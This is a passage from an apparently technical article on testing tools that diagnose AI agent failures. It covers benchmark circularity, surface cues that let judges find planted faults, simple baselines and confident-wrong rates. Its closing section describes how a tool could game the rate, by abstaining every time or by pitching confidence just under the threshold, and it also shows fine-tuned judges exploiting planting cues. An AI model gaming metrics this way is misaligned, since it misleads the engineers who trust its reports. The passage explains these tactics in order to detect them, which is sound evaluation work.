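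The paper shows that AgentTrace works very well on runs with a single cause whose effects spread along recorded dependencies to the error. Every test case was built to fit this pattern, which the tool also assumes. The paper does not show how often real failures fit the pattern, and nothing in the paper suggests that Wang placed the bugs to suit the features. Moving the bugs to random steps and repeating the test with the weights unchanged would be informative and take little effort.

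### A protocol for an independent test

No single precaution removes every form of circularity, so a tester needs several.

1. **Separate authors.** The people who write or collect the cases should not have seen the tool's rules. They should also avoid building the cases from the published list of failure types on which the rules are based, because the shared list would link the two.
2. **Frozen rules.** The developers fix the tool before anyone opens the cases. This includes its prompts, thresholds, weights, fallback answers and model version. If they change anything afterwards, the opened cases become practice material and the next test needs new ones.
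3. **Sealed labels.** The tool and its developers cannot see the labels until all the answers are in, and the annotators cannot see the tool's answers while they label.
4. **Whole fault families held out.** If the rules were learned from cases, the developers remove every case of one family and learn the rules again. If people wrote the rules, the developers switch off those for that family. The tester can then see whether the tool abstains when no rule applies or blames something else. Repeating this for each family shows how much the result depends on the choice.
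5. **Natural failures.** Even a held-out family is one that somebody thought of. The tester should add failures from real use, for example every failure from one month, including those that nobody can explain.
6. **Outside scoring.** People with no stake in the tool score the answers without knowing which tool produced them. They use a list of acceptable answers written in advance, and they report how the result changes if all the unclear answers count as right or as wrong.
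7. **Disclosure.** The report on the test lists every link that remains.

For the invented tool, a disclosure might state that an employee who knew the tool's rules wrote 30 of the 200 cases, that the tool and one of the annotators used models from the same developer, and that the people who built the tool had read some of the incident reports the cases came from. Readers could then recalculate the score without the 30 cases and decide how much to trust the results on the other 170.

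A small team that can't complete all seven steps should prioritize frozen rules and independently collected cases. In the 200-case example, the choice of cases caused the entire fall from 95% to 44%.

These precautions also do not prevent a tool from finding a planted fault through a surface cue, such as an unusual phrase that the planting script leaves. An independent author can leave such a cue by accident, so surface cues need separate checks.

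### Should a rule-based tool be tested on its own rules?

The developers of a rule-based tool may object that testing it on other failures is unfair, because they never promised to find anything beyond their five families. They are right that a test on the tool's own rules is useful. Software engineers run this kind of test, called a regression test, after every change to check that whatever worked before still works. If a new version found only 150 of the 200 planted faults instead of 190, its developers would need to know.

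Such a test supports only the claim that the tool recognises its five families of fault in 95% of the planted cases. A review of dental imaging, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, makes the same distinction. An expert's markings on an X-ray are an adequate reference if developers claim only that their program finds dark areas on that X-ray, but not if they claim that it detects the disease, because the expert judged only the image.

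A regression test also doesn't measure how reliable the tool is on incidents. An engineer uses the tool on a failed run because they don't know which family the fault belongs to. In the independent test, the tool's answers were right 95% of the time for faults inside its families and 12.5% of the time for faults outside them (12 of the 96 cases in which it named a cause). The engineer can't tell from an answer which figure applies.

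The objection would be stronger if the tool abstained on everything outside its families. In the example, it would then get 76 of the 200 cases right and 4 wrong, and abstain on the other 120. Its accuracy would fall from 44% to 38%, but its confident-wrong rate would fall from 44% to 2%. Most engineers would be better off with that tool.

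## How can a tool find the planted fault without understanding the failure?

Suppose a tester who has never seen the tool's rules plants the outdated policy page in 100 refund runs. The planting script always changes the search at step 3, and it leaves out the "last updated" field that the shop's real search results contain. All 100 labels are correct, but a tool can score 100% by always answering "step 3" or by naming the step with the missing field. Neither shortcut would help with the next real failure.

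The step number and the missing field are surface cues, features of a test case that let a tool find the labelled answer without understanding the failure. The wording of a faulty step can also be a cue, and so can traces left by the software that planted the fault, like the ChaosMesh objects in Kuvshinova and Jin's outage data.

### One step gives the answer away

Xu and Gao looked for cues in three benchmarks. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, they propose four tests: input restriction, cue following, residual accuracy and aggregation.

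Input restriction means giving a simple program only part of the trace and checking whether it still finds the labelled step. Most of Xu and Gao's programs score each step separately and choose the highest score:

answer = the step t with the largest s(x_t, t, T)

Here x_t is the text of step t, T is the number of steps, and s is a scoring rule learned from other tasks. A program that applies s to each step separately cannot compare one step with another. If it still finds the fault, a tool can do well on the benchmark without such comparisons.

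They tried this on *Who&When Pro*, whose builders plant errors in successful runs. Two of its eight text-based agent systems, ALFAgent and smolagents, record the agent's reasoning at each step. ALFAgent plays text games about finding and moving household objects, and smolagents runs agents that write code. The scoring rule was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, based on how often words and word pairs occur. It found the labelled step from the reasoning alone in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents runs. GPT-4.1 read the whole ALFAgent runs and found the step in 58.8% of them.

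Some of the wording that gives away the fault is obvious. In 46 of the 53 ALFAgent runs with a planted loop, the reasoning at the faulty step begins "Repetitive loop". In the other seven, the loop is at step 1, before the agent has done anything, and the reasoning begins "No prior actions to repeat". When Xu and Gao deleted these and similar phrases and retrained the classifier, it still found 98.4% of the faults, mostly from ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". In smolagents, about 42% of the other steps have a formatted block of Python code in their reasoning, but none of the faulty steps do. Removing the code did not lower the classifier's accuracy.

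A single step can also reveal a fault without any trace of the planting. In one run the agent cannot find a cellphone and decides that a CD will do, reasoning that both are small handheld devices. A careful reader would notice this mistake without seeing any other step. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests cannot separate plainly stated mistakes from traces of the planting. Either way, a high score on ALFAgent does not show that a tool can check one step against another. The refund run would require that skill, because nothing on the outdated page looks wrong by itself.

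In ALFAgent, a tool can also find the planted error without reading what the agent wrote, because the steps the agent takes after the error contain no recorded reasoning. A tool that always names the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 runs.

In most of the other systems, the position of the fault is a strong cue. Xu and Gao tested a rule that, for each system, always names either the final step or the one before it, whichever was right more often on other tasks. The rule was right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs, and in 78.8% of those from a system called MathChat. *Who&When Pro* also includes runs by two agents that answer questions about videos. Always naming the final step was right in 63.3% of these runs, averaged over the two agents, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. For one of these agents, GPT-4.1 named the final step in 744 of 748 runs.

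### Do the judges use the cue?

A judge may ignore a cue that is available to it. To find out, a tester can move the cue, leave the fault where it is and see whether the judge's answer moves too. Xu and Gao call this cue following and measure it with the rate

F = Pr[f(τ_m) = c(τ_m) | f(τ) = c(τ) and c(τ_m) ≠ c(τ)]

where f is the judge's answer, c is the step that the cue points to, τ is the original trace and τ_m is the trace with the cue moved. The rate covers only runs in which the judge first named the step with the cue and the cue then really moved. F is 1 if the judge always follows the cue.

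On ALFAgent, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with sentences about the task, written by a language model that wasn't told where the fault was. This moved the last step with reasoning from the faulty step to step 30, the end of the run. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, did not follow this cue. None of their 361 combined correct answers from before the change moved to step 30. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made no detectable difference to either model.

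Judges trained on the benchmark's labels performed very differently. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small open models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, twice each. On tasks they had not seen in training, all four judges found the fault in at least 99.7% of the original runs, about 41 points better than GPT-4.1. After the cue moved, their accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points. The smaller model fell to 2.3% in one version and 0.6% in the other.

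The added text was not the main reason. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, and it lowered the score of the single-step classifier, which has no information about where the reasoning stops, by 9 points.

The fine-tuned judges moved few of their answers to exactly step 30, at most 26 of 310 for any judge, but this low rate does not show that they ignored the cue. In one version of the smaller model, 216 of the 304 answers that became wrong landed on step 29, which the strict definition of following does not count. Xu and Gao therefore recommend reporting the loss of accuracy alongside F.

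A team that chose its judge by benchmark score would pick one of the fine-tuned models, and might not notice the problem until it used the judge on agents that record their reasoning to the end. The 8-billion-parameter judges still scored 64% and 69% on the altered runs, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1. They may have learned something useful about mistakes, or they may have relied on the wording cue, which the alteration left in place.

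### A tie that depends on the mix of failures

Residual accuracy is a judge's accuracy on the cases that a cue-based program gets wrong. It matters because two methods with the same score can succeed on different cases. If G is the share of all cases that only the judge gets right, and L the share that only the program gets right, then

accuracy of judge − accuracy of program = G − L

The 108 planted and 55 natural failures discussed earlier come from a benchmark called AFTraj. Xu and Gao used them to compare GPT-4.1 with one of the two trained classifiers, a word classifier that sees only the current turn:

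| Failures | Cases | Word classifier right | GPT-4.1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 108 | 71 | 52 |
| Natural | 55 | 11 | 30 |
| All | 163 | 82 | 82 |

The two methods tie overall, but they are both correct on only 36 cases. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 57%. The classifier found 46 that GPT-4.1 missed, so G and L are both 28% and cancel out.

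Aggregation, the remaining test, asks whether a comparison survives a different mix of cases or a different metric. If w is the share of planted failures, GPT-4.1's lead in percentage points is

lead = 34.5 × (1 − w) − 17.6 × w

GPT-4.1's lead is zero when planted failures make up w = 66.3% of the cases, which is exactly their share in AFTraj. It would lead by about 8 points with equal numbers of planted and natural failures, and by 34.5 points on natural failures alone. The order of Probe and DeepSeek V4 Pro also depends on the mix, but the 95% interval for the planted share at which they tie runs from 38% to 92%, so the test is too small to rank them at most realistic mixes.

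Part of the difference may come from the type of task rather than the planting, because every coding failure in AFTraj is planted, while most failures in its tool-using tasks are natural. On the 68 tool-using failures alone, the word classifier's advantage on planted failures shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Xu and Gao therefore examined 468 failures from tool-using tasks separately. A classifier that read the words of each turn found 64% of the planted faults, while one that used only features such as the speaker's role and the turn's position and length found 45%. Reading the words gave no advantage on natural failures, where the first classifier found 58% of the faults and the second found 63%. Wording thus seems to reveal planted faults in particular. But the second classifier also found most of these natural faults using almost none of the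 text. The patterns it used may be real, since agents could well make more mistakes in some roles than in others, but a tool that relies on them has not diagnosed the failure.

### Blaming every agent

Aegis asks which agents in a conversation were at fault, and more than one can be. Its scores include micro-F1, which pools all the conversations and combines precision P (the share of blamed agents who were at fault) with recall R (the share of agents at fault whom the tool blamed):

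F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A tool can do well on this measure by naming every agent as faulty. If two of five agents are at fault, naming all five gives a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%. On 600 Aegis conversations, a program that was given only the list of agents and named all of them scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and the difference could be due to chance.

Xu and Gao then counted an answer as right only if it named exactly the agents at fault. GPT-4.1 was right in 20.7% of conversations and the program in 1.5%. This second measure is much more relevant to an engineer who has to inspect every blamed agent.

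Inconsistent names also distorted the first comparison. The labels contained 417 agent names that matched no agent on the list, 275 of them only because of differences in capitalization or spacing. After Xu and Gao corrected these, GPT-4.1 led by 4.3 points on micro-F1, and its lead on exact answers hardly changed.

GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, so its ties with simple programs on AFTraj and Aegis are weak evidence of how well the best current judges would do. But the ties show that the benchmarks' headline scores could not distinguish a judge that reads the conversation from a program that does not.

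### Removing cues and unusable cases

Cleaning a test set in advance is better than explaining its scores afterwards. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cleaned a test set for tools that diagnose outages in online services made up of many small programs. The methods of planting faults in these services are similar to those used for AI agents, although the outages are not agent failures.

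A screening of 542 cases from eight public datasets left 348. The most common reason for exclusion, in 69 cases, was a disturbance before the fault, during the period a tool needs as an example of normal operation. In 56 cases, neither a language model nor an automatic check found any evidence of the fault in the data. A tool that names the correct cause in such a case has probably guessed or used some other cue. Other cases had incomplete data, several faults at once, or labels that contradicted each other.

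Bi and colleagues also deleted the fault-planting software's own processes, log lines and events. They withheld the type of fault from every tool because it would reveal the answer. They also told the coding agent Codex not to try to identify the source dataset.

A tool can also guess from a short list of possible culprits, and this shortcut is harder to remove. RCAEval, one of the sources, has planted faults in only five services per system, so anyone who knows the five can guess the right one 20% of the time. In the 90 cases that Bi and colleagues finally used, drawn from all eight sources, a random guess among all the components in a case had a median 3.45% chance of being correct. The lower figure is a fair baseline only for a tool that has not learned, from its developers or its model's training data, which services receive the faults.

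Strict screening can also make a test too easy. Some of the 56 faults without visible evidence may have left traces that the checks failed to detect, and the rest would have been useful in a separate set for testing whether tools abstain when evidence is missing.

### Repeating the alert

Sometimes the information that an investigator legitimately receives at the start reveals the planted fault. In the refund example, the shop's alert might read "Refund above the limit at step 8". A tool could then answer that the agent paid too much at step 8, which is true but only repeats the alert.

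Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this "alert parroting" in *SIR-Bench*. Their benchmark tests AI agents that investigate attacks on cloud accounts, not tools that investigate failures of AI agents. Of its 794 cases, 475 are real attacks replayed in a controlled environment and 319 are harmless activity that looks suspicious.

A finding counts as new only if it was absent from the alert, is independent evidence for or against an attack, and required a query to a tool. Security engineers list the new findings that a thorough investigation should produce, and the score is

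new-finding recall = expected new findings that the agent reported / all expected new findings

By this standard, "the search at step 3 returned an outdated page" would be a new finding in the refund run, but the overpayment at step 8 would not.

Begimher and colleagues' own agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. It reported far fewer of the expected new findings, so a correct verdict often came with an incomplete investigation. Its exact recall on those findings is unclear because the paper gives 41.9% both overall and for the best of four attack categories, while the other three scored between 18.0% and 35.7%. The average of the four figures, weighted by the number of attacks, is about 34%.

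The scoring can also reward similar wording. A program matches the agent's report to the expected findings by how many words they share. Its results agreed with those of human reviewers 91.3% of the time, but "the attacker downloaded the file" and "the attacker never downloaded the file" share almost all their words despite having opposite meanings.

The attacks also came from a dedicated machine in a separate cloud account. Begimher and colleagues do not report whether an agent could tell attacks from harmless activity by that origin alone. This would be worth checking, because a very similar detail undermined a well-known security test more than twenty years earlier.

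### The intrusion-detection tests of 1998 and 1999

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested programs that detect intruders on computer networks, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) describes more than 200 attacks of 58 types on a simulated network. The laboratory also generated the ordinary traffic artificially, for privacy reasons.

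McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that nobody had shown this traffic to resemble real traffic. The laboratory said it was similar to traffic at Air Force bases but did not publish the statistics behind the claim. McHugh wrote mainly about the 1998 test and argued from published descriptions, so he identified a risk but did not measure its effect.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, measured it for the second test. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looks at one byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if that byte's value never occurred in the training data.

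The version that read the third byte of the sender's address detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original test had detected between 40% and 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. Mahoney and Chan picked the third-byte version after seeing the results, but the versions that read the other three address bytes each detected between 64 and 71 attacks.

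The detector worked because the artificial traffic was too regular. In the training data, only 29 outside addresses opened a connection, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 outside addresses opening connections in real traffic from a university server. When they mixed that traffic into the test, the version of the detector that had found 79 attacks found none.

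Another cue came from the test equipment. Each packet carries a counter that limits how long it can travel, and in many attacks this counter was one lower than in ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines. The labels were correct and the attacks used real techniques, but a detector could find attacks by recognising the machine that sent them.

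An agent benchmark can do the equivalent of mixing in real traffic by planting faults in traces from real use, which contain timeouts, misspelled requests and half-finished tasks. These irregularities make it harder for a tool to find the planted fault by flagging anything unusual. Traces from one company would not represent all agent use, just as traffic from one university server cannot represent every network.

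### Baselines that every benchmark should publish

Benchmark builders can check for most of these cues with very simple programs, and should publish the results beside the tools' scores.

| Baseline | What it uses | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | The number of candidates | 3.45% (median) for Bi and colleagues, but 20% among the five services that RCAEval's builders ever break |
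| Fixed position | The step number | 51% of *Who&When Pro* text runs |
| One step at a time | The words of each step by itself | 100% on ALFAgent and 95% on smolagents |
| Missing fields | Where recorded reasoning stops | 99.7% on ALFAgent |
| Largest deviation | The measurement that rose most abnormally | 39% of the 90 outages used by Bi and colleagues |
| Blame everyone | The list of agents | 49% micro-F1 on Aegis, but 1.5% of exact answers |
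| Repeat the alert | The step where the damage became visible | Not reported for SIR-Bench |

Baselines must learn only from tasks outside the test. The tool and the baselines should run on the same cases, and the report should state how many cases only the tool got right and how many only the baseline did. On one set of *Who&When Pro* video runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 faults that were not at the final step, but it missed 39 that were, so it scored 7 points below a baseline that always guesses the final step.

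The computing power these programs need is no excuse for omitting them. The word classifiers ran on ordinary processors, and Xu and Gao's whole audit, including fine-tuning, took about 20 hours of GPU time.

A benchmark can contain cues even when baselines score low on it. On ALFAgent, a classifier given only whether each step contained reasoning found 8.4% of the faults, because it could not compare steps to find the last one with reasoning. A rule that did compare them found 99.7% using the same information.

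Builders can look for unknown cues by planting shams. They apply the planting software to a successful run as usual, but with a harmless instruction in place of the error. If a classifier can tell the altered step from the steps around it, the software leaves a trace that doesn't come from the error. On ALFAgent, a sham would probably have revealed the missing reasoning before anyone trained a judge on the labels.

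## What is a confident-wrong rate, and how is it calculated?

The confident-wrong rate is the share of cases in which a tool asserts a wrong cause at or above a confidence level fixed in advance. Accuracy doesn't measure this, even on a benchmark without surface cues, because it counts wrong answers and abstentions alike as failures. The difference matters to engineers. In *The Abstention Protocol* (2026), operators of a root-cause tool for data-centre networks report losing twenty minutes to a confident but wrong attribution, because they have to disprove it before the real work can start.

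### Outcomes for three kinds of case

A tool can name a cause, report that nothing went wrong, or abstain. Whether the answer is right depends on the kind of case.

| Tool's answer | The cause can be determined | Clean control | The evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the labelled cause | Right | Not possible | Not possible |
| Names any other cause | Wrong | Wrong (false alarm) | Wrong, even if the guess happens to be true |
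| Reports no fault | Missed incident | Right | Missed incident |
| Abstains | Neither right nor wrong | Neither right nor wrong | Right |

The tester also records the tool's confidence in each answer. Suppose the threshold for a confident answer is 80%, and a tool wrongly names the payment at step 8 of the refund run as the cause. The answer is confidently wrong if the tool reported 90% confidence, but at 55% the tester counts it separately as a hedged mistake. A missed incident does not count towards the confident-wrong rate because the tool has not named a cause, so missed incidents need a separate figure.

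If a tool is given the refund trace without the policy page's text, the answer "The search result is missing, and the wrong limit was in the plan by step 6" counts as an abstention. The operators in *The Abstention Protocol* prefer such answers because they show where to look.

The tester should calculate the rate separately for each kind of case, since a tool can do well on one and badly on another. In *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study of a commercial product of that name, two diagnostic agents working without the product had a false-alarm rate of 67% when nothing was wrong.

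A single confidence score may also fail to warn of both kinds of mistake, answering incorrectly and answering a question that has no answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) gave five small language models factual questions, some of which had no answer. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it was about as high on questions without an answer as on questions they got wrong. When Wagner set a separate limit and threshold for each mistake, an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within both limits and still gave 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% under a single confidence threshold. The extra signal came from the model's internal activations, so the method rarely suits rented models.

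### Two formulas

Let N be the number of cases, K the number in which the tool names a cause confidently, and W the number in which that confident answer is wrong. There are two ways to calculate the rate:

rate over all cases = W / N

rate over confident answers = W / K

A company can use the rate over all cases to estimate how many false leads to expect from 100 incidents like those in the test. The rate over confident answers is more useful to an engineer who has just received a confident answer, because it estimates the chance that the answer is wrong.

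Either rate can mislead when reported alone. A tool that names a cause in only 4 of 100 cases and is wrong in 2 of them has a rate of 2% over all cases, which looks low, but half of its answers are wrong. Another tool might be wrong in only 5% of its confident answers and still produce more false leads because it answers nearly every case.

The literature does not seem to have an agreed definition of the confident-wrong rate. The closest formal match comes from research on selective classification, in which a program may decline to classify an item. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the rate over all cases "generalized risk" and the rate over accepted answers "selective risk". Coverage connects them:

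generalized risk = coverage × selective risk

In this research, a program withholds every answer below the confidence threshold, so all the answers it gives are confident. A forensic tool may also show suspicions below the threshold, such as one with 55% confidence. These count towards coverage but not towards K, so for such a tool the equation should use K/N instead of coverage.

In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) calculates the rate over all cases, with a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.8, and calls it "overconfident-wrong". Okutomi tested GPT-4.1 mini on 532 yes-or-no factual questions. The model was confidently wrong on 21.1% of them when it had to answer every question, and on 2.8% when it could abstain.

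That result overstates the improvement, because the model now answered only 42.7% of the questions, and 25.6% of its answers were still wrong. About three quarters of the remaining mistakes had a stated confidence below 0.8, so they did not count toward the overconfident-wrong rate. The share of questions it answered correctly also fell by half, from 63.9% to 31.8%. Readers can see this because Okutomi reports coverage and selective risk beside the rate. The rate over confident answers remains unknown because the paper does not give the number of confident answers.

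### Two tools on 100 cases

Suppose two tools each receive the same 100 cases, all with a determinable cause, and every cause they name is above the confidence level.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Confidently wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Coverage | 100% | 65% |
| Confident-wrong rate over all cases | 30% | 5% |
| Confident-wrong rate over confident answers | 30% | 7.7% |

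Tool A wins on accuracy, 70% to 60%. Which tool is more useful depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. Then

value of A = 70 − 30c

value of B = 60 − 5c

B is better when 25c exceeds 10, which means c exceeds 0.4. If a right answer saves an engineer 50 minutes and a wrong one wastes 20, c is 0.4 and the tools are equally good. But the 20-minute figure applies only if the engineer notices the mistake. If the engineer believes the tool and the overpayments continue, c is probably well above 1.

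Abstentions can also do harm, for instance if the engineer waited for the tool before starting work. If each one carries a penalty of d, B is better only when c exceeds 0.4 + 1.4d. With d at 0.2, the break-even point rises to 0.68.

### The risk-coverage curve

The results table does not show whether B is better at diagnosis or only more cautious. If A withheld its 35 least confident answers, and 25 of those were wrong and 10 right, it would have 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones, the same as B.

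To find out, the tester sorts A's answers from most to least confident, keeps only the top ones, and calculates the error rate as more are added. Plotting that rate against the share of cases answered gives the risk-coverage curve. For tool A, it might include these points (the figures are invented):

| Answers kept | Wrong among them | Rate over answers kept | Rate over all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
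| 20 | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 4% |
| 65 | 13 | 20% | 13% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

B answered 65 cases, so the fair comparison is with A's 65 most confident answers. At this matched coverage, A has 13 wrong answers and B has 5, which reduces B's lead from 25 wrong answers to 8.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* why this step is necessary. Any single score over all cases gives abstention a value, usually implicitly. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, while the confident-wrong rate over all cases counts it as a right one. So if A withheld 35 answers at random, its rate over all cases would fall from 30% to about 19.5%, although its remaining answers would be no more reliable.

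At matched coverage, a lower error rate can come from better diagnoses or from withholding the right cases. If B is a retrained version of A, the tester can separate the two by counting:

wrong answers after = wrong answers before − mistakes corrected (net) − mistakes withheld

If A was wrong in 20 of the 35 cases that B withholds, A's other 10 mistakes were in cases that B answers. B makes 5 mistakes in those cases, so retraining corrected a net 5. Withholding cases based on A's own confidence would have caught 17 of A's mistakes, 3 fewer than the 20 caught by B's withholding. B's lead of 8 is therefore made up of 5 from better diagnoses and 3 from better withholding.

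Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared a language model trained to withhold some answers to factual questions with the same model without that training but with a confidence threshold, across nine combinations of model and question set. When the threshold used the best of three confidence estimates, about 84% of the answers each method withheld would have been wrong. The trained model's advantage came from answering better. Diagnosing agents is a different task, but a developer who credits a new tool's low error rate to its choice of which answers to withhold should make the same comparison.

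Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. Traub and colleagues argue that the usual version, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, gives too much weight to mistakes in the most confident answers. With 100 answers, a mistake in the most confident one adds about seven times as much to the score as a mistake in the fiftieth. In their alternative, which averages generalized risk, it adds about twice as much. Switching between the two versions changed how methods ranked on five of their six datasets. For a company that will use one threshold, the two confident-wrong rates at that threshold are more informative than either area.

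### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A tool is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A calibrated tool may still fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. For example, a tool that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help an engineer decide which answers to doubt. Another tool might give its right answers 95% and its wrong ones 90%. Its confidence is far too high on the wrong answers, but an engineer could remove every mistake by rejecting answers below a threshold between the two figures.

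*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' risk scores were poorly calibrated but often still useful for deciding when to abstain. On some tasks, the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones almost 90% of the time. On others it did so only around 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A tool can also abstain about as often as it should but on the wrong cases. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to attempt a mathematics problem or pass it to a stronger model. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its decisions were wrong.

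Calibration matters for the threshold because it connects confidence to cost. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, so it beats abstaining when

p > c / (1 + c)

A threshold of 80% therefore suits a company for which a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule in terms of the penalty for abstaining. The rule works only if p is calibrated. If a tool reports 90% for answers that are right half the time, those answers will pass the threshold and still do more harm than good.

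The tester has to set the threshold before the test. Otherwise the developer of tool A could look at its curve and choose a threshold that leaves only the top 20 answers, lowering its rate from 30% over all cases to 1% without changing the tool.

If the threshold has to come from data, it should be set on separate cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each possible threshold on a calibration set, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. Wagner goes further, tuning the thresholds on one set of questions and checking them on another.

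The method of measuring confidence should also be held constant, because how well it works varies with the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests a method in which a model checks its own answer. On the ARC-Challenge questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% with this method, compared with 36.9% with a score based on the average probability of the words in the answer. On TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, the difference was smaller (39.5% compared with 44.4%), and another simple probability score did better than both, at 37.5%.

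Many forensic tools report no confidence scores. The sensible rule is to count every unhedged answer as confident, because an engineer who reads "The payment at step 8 caused the failure" has no reason to doubt it. The tester decides in advance which words, such as "possibly" or "may have", count as a hedge. Such a tool has a single point instead of a curve, but the tester can still compare it with a tool that has a curve by using the point on the curve with the same coverage.

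### The dispute over "inconclusive" in forensic science

Firearms examiners have argued for years about how to count abstentions. An examiner compares the marks on two fired cartridge cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or "inconclusive", which is an abstention. US courts ask for a method's error rate, so how inconclusive answers are counted can affect whether a judge admits the evidence.

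Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons. In 900 of them the cases came from different guns. The examiners wrongly reported an identification in 5, correctly reported an elimination in 572, and answered "inconclusive" in 323. The false-positive rate follows from these counts, but it depends on the rule:

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | False-positive rate |
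|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5 / 577 | 0.9% |
| Neither right nor wrong, but kept in the total | 5 / 900 | 0.6% |
| Right | 5 / 900 | 0.6% |
| Wrong | 328 / 900 | 36.4% |

The second and third rules give the same error rate and differ only in how many answers they count as correct. Examiners were correct in 63.6% of these comparisons if "inconclusive" counts as neither right nor wrong, and in 99.4% if it counts as right.

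In 2016, a council of scientific advisers to the US president suggested leaving inconclusive answers out of the calculation. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is a mistake if the evidence was good enough for a conclusion, and that a panel of experts or the consensus of examiners could decide when it was. Guyll and colleagues object that a panel can be wrong, and that under this proposal an examiner who correctly identified the gun could be marked wrong because the panel thought the evidence too weak. They regard "inconclusive" as neither right nor wrong, because it makes no claim about the guns.

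The dispute also concerns what examiners do when they know they are being tested. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report false-positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. *A call for open science in forensics* criticises this study, known as Ames II, because well over 40% of the answers were inconclusive. Each examiner chooses how much evidence to require before reaching a conclusion, and that choice changes the measured accuracy.

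A similar dispute about handwriting shows that the choice of confidence level matters as much as the treatment of abstentions. In a study by Hicklin and colleagues, examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers, and in 114 of them (3.1%) they reported that the same person had definitely written both. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, leaves out the inconclusive answers, which gives 3.6%, and then adds wrong answers of "probably the same writer", which gives 8.2%. He argues that jurors react to "probably" much as they do to "definitely". Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, deny that the studies he cites support this and maintain that there is no single error rate. They also correct the 8.2% to 9.3% and point out that their own appendix already reported that rate.

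Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) seem right to conclude, in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, that two error rates cannot describe a method with three possible answers, whatever rule is used to count inconclusive answers. A study should therefore publish how often each answer occurred for each true state, so that readers can apply the rule they prefer. They also separate whether an examiner followed the procedure from how well the procedure distinguishes one gun from two.

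The same choice of rule determines whether tool A or tool B has the lower error rate. If B's 35 abstentions counted as errors, its error rate would be 40% and A's would be 30%.

Tests of agent tools do not always need a panel to judge whether abstaining was correct. If two runs have identical traces but different causes, a tool cannot determine the cause from the trace, so abstaining is correct for both. For failures collected from real use, usually nobody can prove that the evidence was insufficient, so abstentions should be reported in a separate column.

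An abstention can also be informative. Guyll and colleagues found that examiners answered "inconclusive" in 35.9% of comparisons with different guns but only 6.5% of those with the same gun. If a forensic tool abstained mostly on clean controls, an engineer could reasonably treat an abstention as weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### How a tool can game the rate

The easiest way to get a confident-wrong rate of 0% is to abstain every time. Swofford and colleagues give the example of a forensic examination method that always answers "inconclusive", which makes no errors but is useless. Its rate over all cases is 0%, and its rate over confident answers is undefined because it divides by zero. Reporting coverage and the number of right answers makes the problem visible, since both are zero.

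In a less obvious version, the tool keeps naming causes but gives each a confidence of 79% when the level is 80%. Coverage stays at 100% and the confident-wrong rate is still 0%. The tester can detect this by counting the confident right answers, which will also be zero, and by reporting the error rate among all the causes the tool named.

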